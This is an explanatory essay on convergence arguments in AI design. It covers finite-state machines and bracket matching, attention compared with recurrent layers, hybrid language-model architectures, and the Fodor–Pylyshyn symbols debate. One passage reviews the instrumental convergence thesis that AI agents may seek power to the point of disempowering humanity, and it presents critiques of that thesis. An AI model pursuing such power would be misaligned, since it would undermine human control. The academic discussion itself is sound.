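# Arguments that every workable fix to an AI design becomes one particular architecture

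## What the argument claims and what it needs to hold

A convergence argument in artificial intelligence (AI) is an argument that every workable fix to one design (the starting design, or X) turns it into another specific design (the target architecture, or Y). Its proponents consider X inadequate as it stands. People have argued in this form that neural networks which reason must implement symbols, that useful AI tools become agents, and that consistent agents maximise expected utility. These arguments matter particularly to AI safety researchers because many of their methods suit only one kind of system, so work on the safety of X has little future if every workable system will be Y.

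An architecture is the parts of a system, what each part does and how they connect. It does not include what the system has learned. Most current AI runs on neural networks. A neural network is a fixed set of equations with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts these until the outputs score well on some task. In the simple network that Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) study in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, one equation computes the next internal state from the present state and the next word, and training sets the matrices in that equation. The architecture includes the equation but not the values in the matrices. Chatbot training typically stops before release. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights.

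An agent is a system that carries out actions itself, whereas a tool gives answers for people to act on. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, based on what it has observed and the goal someone gave it. Quite different architectures can follow the same policy.

### The three premises

Written out in full, a convergence argument looks like this:

1. X lacks some ability A.
2. Every fix that supplies A adds a feature F.
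3. Anything with F is an instance of Y.

Therefore every workable fix of X is an instance of Y.

A fix here is any change to X meant to supply the missing ability, and "workable" means only that the change succeeds. Under these definitions the argument is valid, because any fix that succeeds has F, and anything with F is an instance of Y. The deduction doesn't depend on the premise that X lacks A, but that premise is why a fix is needed. If X already had the ability, people could keep X and ignore the conclusion.

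The deduction also needs F to mean the same thing in both premises. It is easy to show that every fix adds some sort of lasting memory, and then to argue that anything with a memory organised like a computer's is an instance of Y. Even if both claims are true, they don't imply that every fix is an instance of Y, because a lasting memory may be organised differently from a computer's.

The meaning of "workable" can shift too. Suppose a critic produces a fix that supplies A and does not look like Y. The defender answers that it doesn't *really* work because a real solution would have a certain part, which turns out to be the distinguishing feature of Y. "Workable" now means "is Y", and the argument concludes only that every Y is Y. Writing down beforehand what a fix has to achieve, without mentioning Y's parts, guards against this. The criteria could be the inputs it must handle, the accuracy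 it must reach and the time it may take.

A current dispute shows why the wording matters. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, lack continual learning, which is lasting learning from experience while a system is in use. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* leaves open whether a set-up built around a language model could provide it. If such a set-up worked, people could still disagree about whether the model had gained the ability or an added part was doing the learning. Anyone making a convergence argument about language models has to settle that question before saying what the fix turned the model into.

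### A worked case: matching brackets

A small problem from the theory of computation has all the parts of a convergence argument, and a reader can check every step.

The starting design is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a table giving the next state for each combination of current state and incoming symbol. It reads a string once, from left to right, and answers yes or no at the end. Its current state is its only memory. The missing ability is to recognise properly matched brackets nested to any depth, so that `(())` gets a yes and `(()` gets a no.

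A machine with three states can't recognize matched brackets nested up to three deep. A string might begin with nothing, `(`, `((` or `(((`, and because there are four beginnings but only three states, at least two beginnings leave the machine in the same state. If those two are `((` and `(((`, the machine gives the same answer when `))` follows either one, yet `(())` is matched and `((())` is not. The same argument applies to any two different depths, because the closing brackets that complete one fail to complete the other. A machine that handles depth n therefore needs at least n+1 distinguishable states, one for each depth from 0 to n, so no machine with a fixed number of states can handle every n.

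*Automata, languages, and grammars* (Moore, 2019) gives the general rule, the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two beginnings are equivalent if exactly the same continuations make them acceptable, and the smallest machine for a task has one state for each class of equivalent beginnings. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite-state machine can do the task.

So memory without a fixed limit is a forced feature, meaning that every successful fix must have it. The proof covers fixes nobody has thought of yet, because no step depends on how the memory works.

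Matching nested brackets requires unbounded memory, but that memory doesn't have to be a stack. A stack, the obvious choice for nested things, works like a pile of plates. The machine can push a symbol on top, look at the top symbol or pop it off, but it can't reach anything underneath. A stack solves the problem, but so does a counter, as Merrill (2021) points out in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*. The machine adds one for each opening bracket, subtracts one for each closing bracket, rejects if the count would fall below zero, and accepts if it ends at zero. The argument that every working bracket-matcher is a stack machine therefore fails at the premise that anything with F is an instance of Y.

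A defender of the stack could reply that a counter is a stack whose items are all identical. The reply has some merit, since a stack machine can imitate a machine with one counter. But it saves the conclusion by broadening Y to include the counterexample. If every solution is a "stack" in this broader sense, an engineer learns only that every solution keeps track of depth somehow.

One counter is not enough when there are two kinds of bracket. With round and curly brackets there are four beginnings at depth 2, `((`, `({`, `{(` and `{{`, and each needs its own ending, but the counter holds the same number, 2, for all four. At depth n there are $2^n$ beginnings. A separate counter for each kind doesn't help, since the pair would accept `({)}`, where the brackets cross. Adding more counters doesn't help either if the machine must take one step per symbol. By Moore's bound, a machine with k counters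 can reach at most a constant times $t^k$ configurations in t steps, and $2^n$ eventually outgrows that for any k. After 20 opening brackets, three counters have at most $21^3$ = 9,261 joint settings, and there are 1,048,576 beginnings to tell apart. The machine's finite list of states multiplies the 9,261 by a fixed number, which only increases the depth at which the beginnings outnumber the configurations.

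A second kind of bracket requires a machine to store a certain amount of information, but it still doesn't require a stack. Hewitt and colleagues prove that any algorithm, however powerful, has to distinguish $k^m$ sequences of open brackets for k kinds at depth m, which takes about m log k bits. Those bits can be stored in many ways. In an earlier proof by Korsky and Berwick that they describe, a single number of unlimited precision is enough, with division by 2 serving as a push and multiplication by 2 as a pop. *One-Tape Turing Machine Variants and Language Recognition* (2015) describes a machine with no stack that moves back and forth over the written string. It moves right to a closing bracket, goes back to the nearest unmatched opening one, rejects if the kinds differ, and otherwise repeats. Moore notes that if a machine may take extra steps between symbols, two counters are enough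 for any computation. So is a single queue, where the first symbol in is the first out.

The jump from a required feature to a particular architecture also appears in published work. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) tested whether several neural networks that read one symbol at a time could learn to match brackets. It states that recognising two kinds of bracket "requires a model to possess a stack-like component", because counting in real time is not enough. The paper is right about counting, and none of the networks learned the task. But the claim that a model needs such a component depends on what "stack-like" means. If the term covers anything that can recall the open brackets in reverse order, the claim nearly restates the task. If it means an actual part of the machine, the shuttling machine is a counterexample.

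Even the claim that finite-state machines lack the ability holds only if nesting can go to any depth. Hewitt and colleagues cite evidence that clauses nested inside clauses in human language rarely go deeper than 3. For two kinds of bracket at depth 3, a finite-state machine needs only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 states, plus one for strings that no continuation can make valid. The objection to X then becomes one of size. With 100,000 kinds of bracket at depth 3, a network that devotes one unit to each state would need $10^{20}$ units, while their best construction needs 150. That construction stores what amounts to a stack in the network's numbers, although its architecture has no separate stack.

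For finite-state machines, also requiring the smallest possible size does produce convergence on a whole design. Moore shows that any two machines that do the same task with the fewest possible states have the same structure, state for state. A builder who can use even one extra state doesn't have to build that machine.

### Where the "must" comes from

The "must" in the bracket problem comes from a proof. A proof covers every design that meets its assumptions, including designs nobody has imagined, but it does not apply to designs that break one of them. Arguments about AI often rest on something weaker than a proof, so they support weaker conclusions.

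Some proponents argue that a system without F will sometimes give up something it wants that a system with F would have kept. The claim about consistent agents and expected utility is of this type. Such losses give a designer a reason to add F if they actually occur and outweigh the drawbacks of adding it. They don't make a system without F impossible or even unworkable, since many useful machines waste something.

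Competition supports a forecast that F will become common, because customers abandon designs without F or training weeds them out. How common depends on how fierce the competition is. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, discussing why someone might expect ruthlessly goal-driven AI, distinguishes an "external competition argument", an "internal competition argument" and a "training argument", and calls all of them "directionally valid". That seems the right strength of claim for this kind of evidence, which supports a shift towards F but doesn't establish how large it will be.

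Past experience provides the loosest support. If separate lineages or teams have arrived at F before, others may do so under similar conditions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished forced moves, where the alternatives fail, from good tricks, which are merely so useful that they keep turning up. *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?* (Prescott, 2007) applies this distinction to nervous systems. Jellyfish and their relatives largely manage without specialised mechanisms for choosing between actions, and Prescott credits them with some good tricks. He thinks central structures for choosing actions may have been a forced move in vertebrates, because growing brains had to limit the resources used by their connections. If he is right, the same constraint may not apply to an engineer who can add connections easily.

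Biologists also interpret the same record differently. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* suggests that nervous systems may have only a limited number of ways to produce flexible behaviour, because it evolved in distantly related animal groups. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* emphasises diversity and finds convergence particularly in behaviour. Similar behaviour produced by different mechanisms does not support a claim that architectures converge.

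### The space of possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, starts instead from the variety of possible minds. All humans share one brain architecture, so in his picture human minds fill a tiny dot in the space of possible minds. "AI" refers to nearly all the rest, and two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a garden flower. If we consider only minds whose makeup fits in a trillion bits, a claim that all of them have a property F has 2 to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one lacks F has as many chances to be true. He therefore advises people to resist making claims about what all minds do. He also anticipates the circular reply that whatever lacks F is by definition not a mind.

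This objection challenges the premise that every fix adds F. It is strong when the support for that premise is a list of three or four fixes that all happened to have F, but it doesn't weaken a proof. For example, there are infinitely many finite-state machines, and none of them can match brackets at every depth. The space of relevant designs also shrinks once the designs have to perform tasks. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes the multitask hypothesis that fewer internal representations can serve several tasks together than can serve one, so more complex goals have fewer solutions. That is a hypothesis, though, and a small fraction of 2 to the trillionth power can still be an enormous number of designs.

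A design can also be possible without anybody ever finding it. In *Counting arguments and AI*, the blogger segyges replies to arguments from sheer numbers that what matters is whether a landscape is smooth enough for a search to climb, not how large it is. An alternative to Y that no research programme or training run can reach won't rescue X in practice, though Y might be the unreachable one. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, takes a position in between. He expects some traits of human thinking to be common among minds, much as bilateral symmetry is common among animals, and other traits to lie far outside anything that evolved. Minds would then share many features without sharing an architecture.

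### Claims that resemble it

The claim that Y is better than X is a comparison. Test scores can support it, and X remains usable even if it is true. Y may also be better for only one task, in which case it doesn't replace X. Merrill gives the example of strings with equal blocks of three letters, such as `aabbcc`, which a machine with two counters can recognise and a stack machine can't. But a stack machine can handle several kinds of bracket, which real-time counter machines can't.

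The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Power is the usual example. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that such aims would be useful, that agents will pursue them, and that agents will pursue them to the point of disempowering humanity. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank. He finds that the leading defences don't establish the strongest claim. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but perhaps limited predictive use, since one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of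 near-absolute power. This dispute is about goals and conduct rather than architecture, since two agents with nothing in common inside might both seek power, while two with the same architecture might not both do so if they were trained differently.

A third claim is about representations, the internal codes that networks form for their inputs. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, which holds that different networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly for statistical reasons, and corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. Most of the apparent global convergence then vanished, but the networks still matched on which items are near neighbours, though not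 on how far apart they are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) then found that the match in which items are linked extends to the overall skeleton connecting a whole data set, and that it weakens as distances are also required to match.

Models with different architectures can share codes of this kind, and inferring a shared architecture from shared codes is shaky for another reason. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found that randomly initialised ones, which had learned nothing, scored 0.864 on a standard similarity measure, while trained ones scored 0.612. Part of the resemblance therefore comes from the architecture the models already had in common, and that part can't be evidence that different architectures turn into one.

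## Deciding what counts as the same architecture

A convergence argument concludes that a repaired version of X *is* Y. For two systems that do the same job, "is" could mean that they share any of these:

- the same outputs for the same inputs, which is input–output equivalence;
- the same outputs at a similar cost in time and memory;
- the same algorithm, meaning the same steps and representations as well as similar costs, which is algorithmic equivalence;
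- the same algorithm carried out by the same parts, connected in the same way.

Each item demands everything in the items before it.

Two systems can match in outputs, resource use, algorithm or parts without matching in all four. For numbers from 0 to 99, a table of all 10,000 sums gives the same answers as the school method of adding column by column and carrying. For numbers of up to ten digits, the answers still match, but the table needs $10^{20}$ entries while the school method needs about ten steps. Merge sort and heapsort both sort n items in roughly n log n steps, but they use different algorithms. Merge sort joins short sorted lists into longer ones, while heapsort repeatedly removes the largest remaining item from a tree. A child with a pencil can use the same column-by-column algorithm as a mechanical calculator with decimal wheels, though they have no parts in common.

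The neuroscientist David Marr drew similar distinctions in *Vision* (1982). He thought a full account of a system needed three levels: what it computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and how its hardware carries the algorithm out. Two systems can match at the first level and differ at the other two. Architecture, as AI researchers use the word, doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. A network keeps its architecture when it runs on a different chip, so architecture isn't hardware, but it limits which algorithms the network can run.

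In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this layer the functional architecture, meaning the set of basic operations and kinds of memory that a system provides for its algorithms. He called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they do so by the same algorithm on the same functional architecture. He wanted strong equivalence from a computer model of human thought, so besides comparing answers, he looked at whether the model took longer on the problems that take people longer. Researchers can study AI systems in the same way, using running times and patterns of mistakes.

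### Why matching outputs prove too much

In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing found that very different formal systems compute exactly the same functions. A Turing machine moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols, while Church's lambda calculus works entirely by substituting one expression into another. According to the Church–Turing thesis, both can also compute anything a person could work out by following fixed rules. Given unlimited memory, nearly every programming language can compute the same functions too. So if "X becomes Y" means only that some Y could produce the same outputs, Python becomes Fortran and vice versa.

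Neural networks have a result of the same kind. Around 1989 George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others proved universal approximation theorems, which show that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired, given enough units. The theorems don't give a practical limit on the number of units needed or show that training would find the right weights. So the fact that a network can match a symbolic program's answers isn't enough to support the old charge that neural networks are a "mere implementation" of symbol systems.

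Philip Greenspun's tenth rule, a joke among programmers, is that any sufficiently complicated C or Fortran program contains a slow, buggy, improvised version of half of Common Lisp, an unusually rich programming language. Large programs often do acquire their own memory managers and small command languages, which Lisp programmers already had. But these few shared features don't show that the programs have converged on the whole language. A Lisp debugger won't work on the C program, and whoever maintains that program still has to learn how its parts fit together.

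These results all let memory or network size grow as far as the task requires. With a fixed amount of memory, two designs can differ even in their outputs, as in the example of finite-state machines and brackets.

### Attention without the softmax

Whether two language model architectures count as the same depends on which kind of sameness is meant. This is why the titles *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020), *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) and *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) are compatible, even though they seem to conflict.

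A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It keeps a state, usually of fixed size, and updates it at every step. A state-space model (SSM) is an RNN whose update multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds a contribution from the new input. A transformer, the design behind most chatbots, keeps something for every token instead. Each of its attention layers turns token j into a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, both lists of numbers, and stores them in a cache. At token t it also forms a query $q_t$, scores every key so far against that query, and averages the values in proportion to the scores:

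$$o_t=\frac{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{D})\,v_j}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{D})}$$

D is the length of a key. Taking exponentials and dividing by their total is the operation called the softmax.

Katharopoulos and colleagues replace the exponential score with $\phi(q_t)^\top\phi(k_j)$, where φ is a fixed function that turns one list of numbers into another. Leaving the division aside, the output becomes

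$$\sum_{j\le t}\big(\phi(q_t)^\top\phi(k_j)\big)\,v_j^\top=\phi(q_t)^\top\sum_{j\le t}\phi(k_j)\,v_j^\top$$

The query doesn't depend on j, so it can move outside the sum. This leaves a running total, $S_t=S_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)v_t^\top$, and the output before division is $\phi(q_t)^\top S_t$. The divisor comes from a second running total, of the $\phi(k_j)$ alone. The layer no longer needs the old keys and values, so it is an RNN with S as its state.

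For example, suppose φ leaves lists unchanged and the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the values 5 and 7. The state is then (5, 7), and the query (0, 1) returns 7. A third token with the key (1, 0) and the value 3 changes the state to (8, 7). The query (1, 0) now returns 8, or 4 after the division. Scoring the three keys one by one gives the same results, but the state alone doesn't show that the 8 came from a 5 and a 3.

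This is a strong kind of sameness, because one set of weights gives the same outputs whether a computer scores pairs or keeps a running total. But it holds only for the modified layer. Katharopoulos and colleagues point out that exact softmax attention would need a φ with infinitely many entries, so nobody can convert an ordinary trained transformer this way. They also say the recurrent form covers softmax attention "in theory". That is true with an infinite state, but it tells us little about whether the two architectures are the same, much as being able to translate Python into Fortran doesn't make them the same language.

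Dao and Gu extended the link to SSMs. Suppose the old state shrinks by a factor $a_t$ between 0 and 1 at each step, so that $h_t=a_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t$, and the output is $C_t^\top h_t$. By step i, the contribution of input j has shrunk by every factor since it arrived, so it adds $(a_i\cdots a_{j+1})\,C_i^\top B_j\,x_j$ to the output. Collecting these coefficients in one matrix gives the whole layer at once:

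$$Y=(L\circ QK^\top)V,\qquad L_{ij}=a_i\cdots a_{j+1}\ \text{ for } i\ge j,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here C is the queries, B the keys and x the values, and ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication of matrices. When i = j, the product is empty and equals 1. This is attention without the softmax and with an added decay factor.

The matrix form takes time proportional to the square of the text's length, while the recurrence takes time proportional to the length. Both compute the same function, so an engineer can switch between them without retraining. Dao and Gu's method combines them and runs 2 to 8 times as fast as the routine in Mamba, the best-known SSM. They note in a footnote to their title that the connection covers only "certain flavors of attention". Softmax attention, the most common kind, is not included.

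Softmax attention also uses far more memory than a recurrent layer on long texts. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own keys and values. For one head of width 128, the recurrent state is a 128 × 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. Softmax attention instead stores 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value of every token, so its cache matches the recurrent state in size at 64 tokens and reaches 25.6 million numbers at 100,000 tokens.

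A cache also has practical advantages. Many chatbot requests begin with the same text, so software saves work by storing the results for that text. A cache with a separate entry for each token can be shortened to the part that requests share. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running language models, explains that a recurrent state can't be cut at an arbitrary token because it can't be run backwards. Its software therefore saves a few copies of the state at chosen points and replays the text from the nearest one.

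### What a fixed memory cannot copy

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove by counting that softmax attention and a fixed-size state can't always give the same outputs. A model with a fixed-size state reads a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of D, and then has to repeat it. What it writes depends only on its state after reading, so if the state has |S| possible settings, the model can write at most |S| different strings. There are $D^L$ strings it might have to copy, so it gets at most a fraction $|S|/D^L$ of them right. With less than $L\log_2 D-1$ bits of memory, it fails more than half the time.

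In the one-head example, 16,384 numbers at 16 bits each hold 262,144 bits, enough to store about 16,800 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The practical limit may be much higher, because a whole model has many heads and ordinary text is far more compressible than random tokens. But any state of fixed size has a limit. Dao and Gu mention that SSMs are also universal approximators, but this doesn't remove the limit, because approximation theorems let the network grow with the task.

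A limit on copying very long strings might never matter in practice, so Jelassi and colleagues also trained models to copy. Transformers with about 160 million weights learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from roughly a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent models needed. In another test, the models trained on strings of at most 50 letters. The recurrent models' accuracy fell to zero on strings only slightly longer, while a transformer with a suitable method of marking positions stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters.

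They then used a method Pylyshyn would have recognised to look for the algorithm behind the transformer's copying. They planted repeated runs of letters in the strings. Repeats of up to four letters made little difference, but longer ones caused errors, as we would expect if the network looks up the last five or so letters in the original and writes whatever came next.

Pretrained models behaved similarly. When a made-up phone book had at least 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million weights found numbers more accurately than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text. The smallest transformer was also better than the largest Mamba at copying ordinary passages, even though the large Mamba models had enough bits to store them. The counting argument can't explain that result, so how the two designs learn must matter too. Recurrent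 models did handle longer inputs perfectly when the search key came before the text, because they could ignore everything except the match.

Wen and colleagues prove that chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, doesn't make up for a recurrent neural network's (RNN's) limited memory. Suppose one person runs the RNN on the text and hands its state to a second person, who has the question. The second person can run the model for as many more steps as they like, but all they have from the text is what the state contains. If memory grows more slowly than the text, then once the text is long enough, the model fails at tasks as simple as naming the i-th token.

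Two other fixes do work. One lets the model search its own context with patterns, as a programmer would search a file. The other adds a single transformer layer at the end. With either of these and chain of thought, a small linear RNN can do anything a Turing machine can do in polynomial time. A search tool that could only look up which token follows a given one would not be enough. It would fail on a text with the same filler in every second position, because nearly every search would return the filler.

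Exact recall from texts of any length therefore requires storage that grows with the text and that the model can consult after it receives the question. An attention layer provides this, and so does a search tool, though the two share no parts. Similarly, the bracket-matchers all needed unbounded memory, but not all of them needed a stack.

Wen and colleagues also show that transformers can imitate RNNs by reproducing the RNN's update one elementary operation at a time. By their theorem, an update of a million operations takes about a million extra steps of written reasoning. The transformer reaches the same final answer but uses far more computation.

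Wen and colleagues also tested models of about 1.3 billion weights on questions that required two relevant paragraphs out of up to eight. The pure RNN's accuracy fell the most as irrelevant paragraphs were added, and a hybrid with only four attention layers did much better. When the relevant paragraphs came last, every model's accuracy stayed steady.

### What builders chose

Jelassi and colleagues recommended hybrids in 2024, and by late 2025 several companies were releasing them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next interleaves full attention, which can consult every earlier token, with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet (vLLM, 2025), using three recurrent layers for each attention layer. *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs* reports performance comparable to conventional models with 32 billion weights, using less than a tenth of the training compute. Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*,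 judged that Qwen3-Next underperformed Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, though Qwen3-Next had trained on less than half as much text. He thought its successor Qwen3.5, with 397 billion weights and roughly the same mix of layers, settled the question of whether the design scales.

The best controlled comparison comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a hybrid and a full-attention model by the same recipe. They report that the hybrid scored 51.0 against 47.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and 84.3 against 81.3 on RULER, a set of long-text tests. The hybrid also needed up to 75% less cache, because three in four of its layers don't keep one.

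They tried other ratios in smaller models and measured perplexity, where lower means better prediction of new text:

| Recurrent layers per full-attention layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (all full attention) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Some mixing clearly helped, but the one-to-one and three-to-one ratios performed practically the same. *Kimi Linear* cites the extra running cost as the drawback of the one-to-one mix. The three-to-one ratio is a good compromise for that company's costs, but these results don't show that it is necessary.

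MiniMax, another Chinese company, moved in the opposite direction. A MiniMax keynote (2025) describes its M1 model as a hybrid of linear and softmax attention. Its next model, M2, used full attention in all 62 layers. MiniMax (2025) explained that efficient attention still had "some way to go" before it could definitively beat full attention in an industrial system. LMSYS (2025) lists the engineering problems MiniMax reported, including that linear attention is more sensitive to rounding and makes it harder to reuse computation across prompts that begin with the same text. MiniMax also tried a hybrid in which some layers attend only to recent tokens, but it stayed with full attention, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. For M3, the company turned to sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selection of earlier ones, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax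 teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

Moonshot kept its hybrid and made it much larger. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and 93 layers, of which 69 are recurrent and 24 use full attention. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each recurrent layer keeps a 128 × 128 matrix per head in place of a cache. K3.1 Pro, from November, keeps the 69 recurrent layers but changes the other 24 to sparse attention, so Moonshot was still replacing one of the hybrid's two main parts after settling on a hybrid. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that a learned index picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query, while the rest stay available for later queries.

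Whether every workable repair of a recurrent model turns it into a transformer depends on what "transformer" means. If it means anything with searchable storage that grows with the text, the claim is true for exact recall at any length, and the proof covers repairs that nobody has built yet. If it means the transformer's parts, K3 is a counterexample, since about three quarters of its layers are recurrent. The claim that everything becomes a hybrid also fails, because M2 worked without any recurrent layers.

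*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defends a more careful version of the hybrid claim. Chen and colleagues propose that capable models converge on a class of designs with two channels, one a compact running state and the other a searchable store of the original text. Their evidence for the store is good. A tiny recurrent model with a state of 64 numbers failed 99.4% of the time on a hard recall test, and adding one full-attention layer cut its errors to zero. As they acknowledge, the layer also added memory, and the counting argument shows that some extra memory was unavoidable.

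Their evidence that the recurrent channel is necessary is weaker. They argue that attention with a fixed number of layers can't follow certain long chains of updates, but this argument relies on an unproved conjecture about circuits and excludes chain of thought, which current chatbots use routinely. They cite work by Rawat and colleagues that found no uniform advantage for hybrids once models could write out their reasoning.

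Chen and colleagues also surveyed 140 architectures released between July 2023 and May 2026. Of these, 61 were hybrids, and in 57% of the hybrids full attention made up between a twelfth and a quarter of the layers. Despite this clustering, they found at least sixteen different mechanisms for the compressed part. They accept that running costs alone could explain the trend, and they call convergence across the whole industry a conjecture. The survey supports a forecast that mixed designs will stay common while long caches are expensive. That forecast is about costs and broad layout, and it doesn't imply that the designs will share an algorithm or have identical parts.

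The designs come closest to sharing an algorithm in their recurrent layers. Kimi Linear and K3 use Kimi Delta Attention, and Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet. Both methods correct the state instead of just adding to it. In the example above, such a layer would look up the key (1, 0), find 5, compare it with the new value 3 and write the difference. At full strength, the state would end as (3, 7) instead of the (8, 7) that adding would give. To forget old information, Gated DeltaNet fades a head's whole state at one rate, while Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate rate for each row. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that when all those rates are equal, Kimi Delta Attention's update reduces to Gated DeltaNet's.

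The finer control seems to help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points in models of 5 to 15 billion weights. The AliceAI developers adopted Kimi Delta Attention, again at a three-to-one ratio. But they took it from Moonshot, which had designed it as an extension of Gated DeltaNet. The algorithms are nearly the same because one team built on another's work, so their similarity doesn't show that every workable design leads to the same architecture.

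## Checking whether every fix has been considered: neural networks and symbols

The bracket-matching proof covered every possible fix at once, but most convergence arguments work by elimination. Their proponents sort the possible fixes into a few kinds, rule out all but one, and conclude that any fix that works must be of the remaining kind. The argument fails if the list of kinds is incomplete. The best-known argument of this type is that a neural network able to think must implement a system of symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) against the connectionists, who proposed neural networks as models of the mind.

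### The 1988 argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn started from the observation that the abilities to think particular thoughts come in groups, a property they called systematicity. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) write in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that it would be odd to find a person who understood "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs". Someone who had memorised an enormous phrase book instead of learning English wouldn't have systematicity, because they could have learned any page without the others.

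They explained systematicity by symbols. A classical system, in their terms, meets two conditions. Its complex representations have parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. Its processes also respond to that arrangement, so a single rule can take any expression of the form "P and Q" and write down P, however long P is. They meant "parts" literally, in that the physical state that stands for "A and B" contains the state that stands for A, much as a written sentence contains its words. If "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" have the same parts, a system that can build one should be able to build the other.

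The networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind represent each thought with a node or a pattern over many units. A designer might label one node "A and B" and connect it to another labelled "A", so that activating the first activates the second. But only the label has parts, and the network would run the same without it. Such a network could have a node for "dogs chase cats" but none for "cats chase dogs", or could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". They saw no such gaps in human minds.

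In this convergence argument, X is a network whose representations have no parts, and it lacks systematicity. The feature every fix supposedly has to add is structured representations, with processes that respond to the structure, and Y is a classical symbol system. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) restates the argument as a dilemma. Either a network isn't systematic, and so fails as a model of thought, or it is systematic only because it "merely implements" a classical system, and so we learn nothing new about thinking from it.

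### Why the level comes first

Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that anyone arguing about cognitive architecture first say which level of analysis they mean. In one of their examples, an engineer could correctly describe the VAX, a computer of the time, as a network in which activity spreads and pushes elements past thresholds, which sounds like a brain. But at the level where its states represent things, the VAX was a conventional computer that stored and fetched symbols. So discovering that the brain is a network of neurons doesn't settle how its representations work, and their argument was only about representations.

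The philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1993 that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. As Russin and colleagues explain, Fodor and Pylyshyn infer that networks lack systematicity from basic features that all networks share. A network that implements a classical system also has those features, so the argument would show that it lacks systematicity too. Everyone in the debate agrees that such networks are possible, and Fodor and Pylyshyn never say why the argument doesn't apply to them.

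They could reply that their argument covers only networks in which the nodes themselves are the representations. In an implementation, the nodes are just the machinery underneath the symbols, so the argument wouldn't apply. But this reply makes the argument much narrower. It now rules out only networks whose representations have no parts, and leaves open whether patterns of activity could combine in some way that isn't classical. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, made the related complaint that the argument assumes connectionists avoid structured representations, when many had tried to build them.

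### The fixes they ruled out

Fodor and Pylyshyn considered several fixes. In one, the network represents a thought as a set of features, such as "dogs as subject" and "cats as object". This separates "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs", but it fails when there are two clauses. "Dogs chase cats and foxes fear wolves" has the same features as "dogs fear wolves and foxes chase cats". More specific features, such as "dogs as chasers of cats", would tell them apart, but then the network would need about as many features as a language has sentences.

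A designer could also add a node for "cats chase dogs" whenever there is one for "dogs chase cats". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that a mechanism has to enforce systematicity, rather than the designer just stipulating it. The only such mechanism they knew of was classical architecture. Giving the features a grammar would work, but they regarded that as conceding their point.

Their last step was to report that the field had "no serious proposals" for putting this kind of structure into connectionist architectures. But Smolensky (1987) had already presented one at a conference, so the claim was arguably out of date when it appeared in print. In a young field, the lack of a proposed alternative is also weak evidence that none exists.

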